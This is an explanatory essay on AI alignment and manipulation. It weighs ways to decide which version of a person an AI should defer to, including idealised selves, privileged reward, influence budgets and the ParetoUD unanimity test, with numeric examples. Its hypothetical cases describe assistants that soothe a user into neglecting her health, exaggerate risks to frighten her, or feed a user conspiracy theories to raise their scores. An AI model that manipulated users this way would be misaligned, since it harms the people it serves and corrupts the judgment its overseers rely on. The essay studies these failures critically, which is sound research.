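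Developers and lawmakers have to act before philosophers agree on what separates advice from manipulation. In their constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues say they prefer judgment to rules because it adapts better to new situations, though it is harder to predict and evaluate. They favour firm rules where mistakes would be very harmful, where there is reason to distrust individual judgment, or where a lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". If Byrnes is right that a capable persuader tends to classify its own influence as advice, there is reason to distrust a model's judgment about its own influence, which favours firm rules. But those rules need a definition of manipulation, and we lack one except for plain cases such as lying.

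Lawmakers face a similar choice over intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) examined the draft of the European Union's AI Act, including its ban on manipulative techniques used "purposefully". The paper proposes interpreting that word in terms of incentives, covertness and the same planning-based notion of intent that Carroll, Chan and colleagues use. It treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

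On this reading, a court would still have to decide when a neural network is planning. On a stricter reading, where only a human purpose counts, the developers of Alice's assistant might escape the ban because they meant only to satisfy her. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a way to avoid both problems by calling an algorithm manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. A court could then ask whether the developers had checked what months of training on satisfaction might do to users, without having to decide what the assistant intended.

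Laws differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, manipulating a financial market is an offence in the United States only if it is intentional, while British regulators don't require intent. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require intent either, though courts still treat it as important evidence because manipulation is so hard to prove without it.

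Personalised messages make proof harder still. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have responded to an advertisement. That test is of little use for judging a message written for one individual at one particular moment. A company that sends millions of such messages may also be unable to monitor them all or recover them later.

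## Deciding which version of the overseer has authority

A developer who can't define manipulation could still try to decide which version of an overseer to follow when the versions disagree. For example, natural Bob wants the AI to leave him alone, while influenced Bob wants more conspiracy theories. Alice asked her assistant for help with her diet in January, but by June she was glad it had dropped the subject.

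Giving authority to the starting self would lock in whatever that self believed. The developer could instead give authority to an idealised version of the person who knows more and thinks more clearly. Other options are to follow the person's own wishes about how they change, or to act only when every version of the person agrees.

### What an idealised self would want

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* considers what the Ancient Greeks should have done if they had been forced to program a powerful AI. They could have noticed that people sometimes change their minds, and told the AI to work out what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Writing in the values they already held could have forced later generations to live by them, and telling the AI to do "what's right" would not have worked because a program needs a question it can compute.

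Philosophers developed similar ideas long before anyone applied them to AI. Roderick Firth (1952) analysed moral judgments by how an ideal observer would react, where this observer must know everything and be able to imagine all of it vividly. Richard Brandt (1959) set a somewhat lower standard, requiring someone fully informed, impartial and calm, but otherwise normal.

Full-information theories apply the idea to what is good for one person. In an example from Peter Railton (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him.

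The best-known version in AI is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. In his simplest example, someone chooses box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving them box B goes against their choice but gets them the diamond they wanted. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do this for humanity as a whole, by acting on what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...". "Coherent" means that the AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

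Idealisation seems to give the right answer for Alice. If she had an accurate picture of her health, she would presumably object to months of soothing. An idealised Alice would also know if her doctor had discovered that the diet was unnecessary, whereas a record of her wishes in January would not reflect that discovery.

### How idealising can change the answer

Suppose Alice has a reason to take a blood test because she doesn't know what it would show. If what is good for her is whatever she would want with full information, she has no reason to take it, because a fully informed Alice would already know the result. Robert Shope (1978) called this kind of mistake the *conditional fallacy*. It occurs when someone defines a fact about a person by what would be true under some condition, but meeting that condition would change the fact.

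Railton's theory avoids this counterexample by treating the idealised self as an adviser. The informed Alice has no use for a blood test herself, but she would want the real Alice to want one.

However, an adviser has to care about the person they are advising, and idealisation may weaken that concern. Dai has pointed out that if a person's values include selfishness, their idealised self may act for its own benefit instead of the real person's. Vladimir Slepnev noted that an idealised person might conclude that they were probably living in a simulation and behave differently as a result. That conclusion would be correct if an AI was simulating them to work out their opinions.

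Christiano had a similar worry, which is partly why his approval-directed agent relies on only a few hours of imagined thought. In the essay that Arbital reproduces, he says that someone who thinks for a very long time may come to care less about the real world. He considers this problem particularly severe for an earlier proposal of his, which relied on what he calls a "truly outlandish process of reflection".

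A few hours of ordinary thought are easier to predict and less likely to transform the person thinking, but they are also less likely to correct a deep mistake. Alice could check a claim about her blood pressure in an afternoon, but she might need much longer to decide how much comfort to give up for her health. Christiano hopes to move to more powerful overseers gradually, much as in the proposal to delegate authority from each day's self to the next. The early overseers then have to recognise which changes to their successors are improvements.

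### Several ideal selves

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on AI risk, raises a more general difficulty in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). A person can be idealised in many ways, and the resulting selves may reach different conclusions about what the person should value. If they do, it is unclear what makes one of them the authority.

Imagine one copy of Alice spends a year with doctors who treat her illness, and another spends a year with people who have lived contentedly with it. Afterwards, each reads everything the other has read. The first still thinks Alice should diet strictly, and the second still thinks she shouldn't organize her life around the illness. Neither has made a factual error. Asking which route Alice would choose on reflection may not settle which is better, because her two copies might disagree about that as well.

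Carlsmith doubts that facts about hypothetical selves can relieve a person of deciding what to value. Reflection is still useful, since Alice can learn from both copies, but this is a serious problem for an AI that needs a single target.

Yudkowsky anticipated disagreement of this kind. He used the term *spread* for uncertainty about where an extrapolation would end up, and wanted the AI to be reluctant to act where the spread was large. That seems sensible, though the AI will often do least on the questions where people most wanted guidance. The amount of disagreement the AI finds also depends on which routes it considers, and it would find none if it only imagined Alice spending the year with doctors.

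Manipulation can return through the choice of how to idealise Alice. Dai has warned that an AI could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, even while sincerely trying to help. An idealised Alice who hears every argument will hear those too. A designer could stipulate that she is never fooled, but then the AI would have to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones to predict her conclusions, and that is much of the difficulty in telling advice from manipulation.

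### Scoring everything by one privileged self

Carroll and colleagues represent appeals to an ideal self with an objective they call *privileged reward*. The designer chooses one cognitive state, θ\*, as the correct one and uses it to judge every step:

U_PR(ξ) = R_θ\*(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ\*(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ\*(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

If θ\* is the person's cognitive state at the start, this is the same as initial reward. With an idealised θ\*, the AI can't raise its score by changing the judge, but it may still have a reason to change the actual person.

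Suppose an idealised Alice gives 10 points to each week in which the real Alice eats well and 0 to every other week. With honest advice, the real Alice eats well in half of the weeks. If the assistant frightens her by exaggerating the risks, she eats well every week. Over ten weeks, honest advice earns 50 points and frightening her earns 100.

The idealised Alice might deduct points for the scare tactics. If she deducts more than 5 points a week, honesty scores higher. This protects the real Alice only if the designer knows what her ideal self thinks of the assistant's methods as well as its results.

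Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a designer might try to find a person's true reward function. One is to infer it from the person's actual feedback, after correcting for mistakes and biases. This requires an accurate model of the person's irrationality. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have shown that, in general, nobody can learn both a person's biases and their preferences from behaviour alone. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. We assume the first because of what we already know about people.

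The other way is to put the person in ideal conditions and ask them. A developer can arrange for Alice to be well rested and well informed, but can't make her omniscient. Carroll and colleagues' analysis covers only cognitive states that the person could reach.

A more modest option is to idealise only the person's beliefs. The AI's score would then be the rating Alice would give its actions if she understood her medical condition. This would penalise an assistant that soothed her with false claims about the risk. It would be less effective against one that calmed her without changing her beliefs, because her calm might still affect her ratings.

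*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the underlying assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. It argues that preferences leave out the "thick" meaning of values, which is carried by words that both describe and evaluate. Alice might describe the soothing as kind or as patronising. A reward function could record how much she liked it but not her reason, which may be what she would want to reconsider.

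### Following the person's own wishes about change

People can care about how they change without imagining a perfect self. Alice might welcome a change of mind caused by new medical evidence but reject one caused by being soothed. An AI could treat such wishes as instructions about which influences to allow.

Christiano described the problem in roughly these terms when he and Dai discussed his definition of alignment in 2018. He expected society's values to keep changing, and said that people have preferences about how those values change. New technology or the need to compete economically or militarily might change them in ways people reject.

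Dai objected that this makes the problem sound easier than it may be. He compared it with saying that mathematicians have preferences about how their mathematical beliefs change. Many mathematicians would reply that they want true beliefs, and that any preferences about the process are their best guesses about how to reach the truth. If there are also truths about what people should value, people's wishes about how their values change could be mistaken. An AI that followed those wishes could then help people reach the wrong values.

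He also thought Christiano's description understated the stakes. If people only have preferences about how their values change, a future shaped by values that changed in the wrong way is still shaped by their values, which is some consolation. But if there are correct values and people fail to reach them, the loss could be much greater.

Christiano did not think his description depended on denying moral truth. Someone who believes in moral truth can want their values to end up matching it. People who don't believe in it can still be wrong about what they want, because that may depend on facts they don't know, including where a process of change would lead. He asked for an example of a mistake that an AI would need to worry about only if moral truth existed.

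Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI for help working out their true values by a particular method. If there is no moral truth, he said, the AI can only check that the user really wants to use the method. If there is, the AI could also predict whether the method would work, and warn the user if not. Christiano replied that he meant "want" in his idealised sense, so the AI should give the warning in either case.

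This answers Dai's example, but it again relies on idealisation. The wishes that count are those the person would have if they knew where the method led, and there may be several ways to supply that knowledge.

Dai raises a harder case in another discussion. Some people are certain of their values and see no need for moral development, so they could tell an AI to block any message that might change their minds. Dai couldn't protect himself this way because he is unsure of his values and wants to keep learning. If an AI follows everyone's stated wishes about change, it gives the strongest protection to the people who are most certain, including Bob after he has been influenced. If it follows their idealised wishes instead, it may have to overrule someone who has clearly said they don't want to hear any arguments.

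*How to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out that the same change in values can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. The believer and the AI's developer could therefore agree that the AI should prevent corruption but disagree about whether it should deliver the message.

### Whether this is part of alignment

Dai compares people's values to image classifiers, programs that label ordinary photographs well but fail badly on pictures altered to fool them. He suspects that human values make sense only in a fairly small range of situations. An AI could take people outside that range by giving them great power too quickly, or by inventing options that some part of them can't resist. Even an AI trying to improve the world for people might, in effect, be searching for situations in which their judgment fails.

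Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought this comparison was weaker than it looks. He argued that people can reason explicitly as well as react, and should sometimes notice when a situation is too strange for their first reaction to be reliable. Explicit reasoning has also worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that reasoning and first reactions can check each other, but said they can also go wrong in the same direction. He gave cults and conspiracy theories as examples of people exploiting this in others.

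Christiano agreed that the danger was real but wanted to keep it separate from alignment. He defined alignment so that an AI that tries to help people but corrupts their values by mistake is still aligned. He expected the two problems to need quite different techniques, and estimated that work on how values change would do about a tenth as much good as work on alignment. Dai thought the two risks were similar in size. He worried that treating the corruption of values as a matter of competence would make it seem unimportant, and argued that AI designers have a duty to prevent harm that their systems make worse.

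Their practical disagreement was smaller than this suggests. Dai estimated that about 20 people were working full time on what AI systems are trying to do, and nobody on the corruption of values. He said the second problem should have at least two people even if the risk were ten times smaller. Christiano agreed that ten to one was about the right ratio. He also accepted that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most.

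Whether or not researchers call this alignment, someone has to stop an AI from damaging the judgment that it relies on for guidance.

Christiano thought that people who cared about the problem could already do a fair amount about it, provided their AI was aligned. In an extreme version, a person would reflect and grow in isolation, on their own schedule, while AI systems handled the competition outside. The person would take control of their resources once they were ready. He was more worried that most people don't care how their values change. Dai saw this as a reason for designers to act, since it is easier to persuade a few AI designers to build systems that protect people's values than to persuade every user to ask for them.

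### Judging how a change came about

Nora Ammann, who studies how AI might affect human values, calls the underlying question the problem of legitimate value change. She argues that AI can do harm both by causing illegitimate changes and by preventing legitimate ones. A recommender system causes an illegitimate change if it makes a user a conspiracy theorist, and an assistant prevents a legitimate one if it holds a user to views they would otherwise have outgrown.

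Her approach looks at how a change happens, particularly whether the person can direct it and object along the way. The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) describes people who work towards caring about something they don't yet fully value, such as a student who takes a music class hoping to come to love classical music. The student can't yet judge the music as she will later, but she chose the class and can leave. Alice didn't choose the soothing, and it weakened the worries that would have led her to object.

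This test explains why the student's change seems more legitimate than Alice's, without requiring an ideal self to approve of either. The test is hard to apply when the influence affects a person's ability to object. Influenced Bob can leave at any time but doesn't want to. An auditor would have to ask whether he was free to object during the conversion, which brings back disputes about hidden influence and pressure.

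*Constructive Alignment* proposes that an AI should improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. It turns some of these ideas into five constraints, each of which limits a different effect on the person. Alice's case shows how the constraints differ.

| Constraint | What it limits | Months of soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among short-term wants, goals, identity and values | Passes if Alice stops feeling torn |
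| Reflective endorsement | How much the person regrets the course of events at the end | Passes, because Alice is content |
| Bounded influence | How far preferences move from a chosen baseline | Fails if the limit is tight enough |
| Epistemic integrity | Growth in factual errors that shape preferences | Fails if the soothing misleads her, passes if it only calms her |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while the AI is unsure what she wants | Depends on how unsure the AI is |

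An AI must satisfy all of these constraints, so failing any one of them rules out the soothing. But the first two can favour it. Alice used to want both fast food and good health, and the assistant reduced the conflict by weakening her concern for her health. The paper expresses the hope that systems will bring people's goals into line with their deeper commitments, but the formula measures only how much the layers disagree.

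Reflective endorsement, like final reward, uses the person's final preferences, θ_T, so the AI is judged by a person it has already changed. The paper mentions an alternative that would require approval over a longer period, which would help if Alice objected at some point during those months.

Most of the protection therefore comes from bounded influence. Write Δ(t) for the distance between the person's expected preferences at time t under the AI's policy and under the baseline. The AI must satisfy two limits:

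Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

The first limit catches gradual soothing because it measures how far Alice has moved from the baseline in total, however slowly. The second gives the AI a budget, B, for influence over the whole period. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational AI, the paper suggests a human tutor.

If an AI moves a pupil's preferences by 1 unit and the change lasts, it uses 1 unit of budget at every later step. Oddly, this means that an AI with a budget of 20 could give the pupil a love of mathematics that fades within 20 steps, but not one that lasts much longer. The measure also compares averages, so an AI that pushed a moderate voter to one political extreme or the other, with equal probability, might leave the expected preferences unchanged and use none of the budget.

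A better measure could fix both of these faults. Choosing the baseline and the size of the budget is harder, because it means deciding what to compare influence against and how much of it is acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* says that its constraints reflect value judgments and are not the only reasonable ones. It also acknowledges that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

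### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing one version of the person or defining legitimate influence. They would reject any AI policy that at least one version of the person thinks would make things worse than if the AI did nothing.

To state this exactly, let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that the person, in cognitive state θ, would expect to assign to everything that happens under policy π. The policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

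EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where π_noop is the do-nothing policy and Θ contains every cognitive state the person could reach. Each self compares two totals on its own scale, so nobody has to decide whether 100 points from natural Bob are worth as much as 100 from influenced Bob. Under real-time reward, an AI could act against the preferences of both selves in order to reach the one that gave higher scores. This test doesn't allow that.

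Doing nothing always passes, because it is at least as good as itself. To keep the AI from doing nothing when something better is available, Carroll and colleagues add a second condition and call the result *ParetoUD*. The AI must pick a passing policy that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

In Bob's case there is nothing better to find. Natural Bob gives −100 to each exposure to conspiracy theories and 10 to being left alone, while influenced Bob gives 100 and −100. Over three steps, their totals are:

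| Number of exposures | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 |

Each exposure lowers natural Bob's total by 110 points compared with leaving Bob alone, so he rejects any policy that includes one. Over H steps with k exposures, his total is 10H − 110k, which is below the do-nothing total of 10H whenever k > 0. He also rejects a policy that exposes Bob at random, because its expected number of exposures is above zero.

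Influenced Bob hates inaction, but he can't reject it because inaction is the standard of comparison. The result is therefore the same whichever Bob is present at the start. Diana's trainer also can't nudge her to exercise, because her numbers are identical.

The constrained real-time objective reaches inaction in a different way. It maximises real-time reward, but only over policies that leave the person's cognitive states developing as they would have without the AI:

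P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

If Bob starts in his natural state, exposing him at any step before the last breaks this condition. Exposing him at the last step doesn't break it, because no later evaluation is left to change, but natural Bob would score that action −100, so the best policy is never to expose him.

### A tutor whose influence passes

The two objectives give different answers when every self welcomes the influence. Suppose a tutor can give a bored pupil up to three lessons. Without lessons, the pupil stays bored. The first lesson makes the pupil keen on mathematics, and three are enough to pass an exam.

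Both pupils rate passing the exam 6 and free time 0. The bored pupil rates each lesson −1 and the keen pupil rates it 5.

| Lessons | Bored pupil's total | Keen pupil's total | At least as good as no lessons for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | 5 | No |
| 2 | −2 | 10 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | Yes |

Both versions of the pupil prefer the full course to no lessons, so ParetoUD selects the course even though the lessons change the pupil. The bored pupil dislikes every lesson and would reject a course that stopped early, but accepts the whole course for the sake of the exam. The constrained real-time objective rules out the course because the early lessons change the pupil, so the tutor does nothing.

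The influence is acceptable because the bored pupil already wanted something that the lessons provide. The keen pupil's enthusiasm doesn't justify the lessons by itself. If the bored pupil rated passing the exam 2 instead of 6, their total for the course would be −1, and they would reject it however much the keen pupil enjoyed it.

*Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD because inaction always counts as acceptable, and predicts that ParetoUD would often recommend it in practice. The tutor's case shows that inaction can lose to a better policy, but the criticism is fair in most realistic cases. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their own proposal, and add that if no action is unambiguously good, developers might reconsider whether to build the system at all.

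### Who gets a veto

Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the number of possible selves grows. Suppose an AI were persuasive enough to convince the pupil that school is a plot, and the convinced pupil would rate each lesson −50. The course would then score −144, so this version of the pupil would veto it, even if nobody ever intended to create that version. A more persuasive AI can bring about more cognitive states, so it has more potential objectors to satisfy before it can teach the course.

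Ignoring the far-fetched selves would require someone to decide which ones are far-fetched. Developers might do this by recording the preferences of a service's existing users. But if the service had already turned all of those users into conspiracy theorists, the record might not include natural Bob. Influenced Bob would then be the only judge, and exposing him every time would pass by 300 to −300.

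The method also depends on the selves understanding what they are judging. Carroll and colleagues' reward functions include people's mistaken beliefs. If every version of Alice wrongly thinks that her diet has little effect on her health, they may all prefer being soothed to having no assistant. The designer could correct their beliefs before using their preferences, but would then need to know the truth about her health and decide how much to tell each of them.

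Finally, the do-nothing baseline can again protect influence from sources other than the AI. Suppose that without the AI, a website would expose Bob to conspiracy theories at all three steps. Blocking the website would raise natural Bob's total from −300 to 30 but lower influenced Bob's from 300 to −300. Influenced Bob would therefore veto the block, even if the real Bob had never seen a conspiracy theory and had asked for the website to be blocked.
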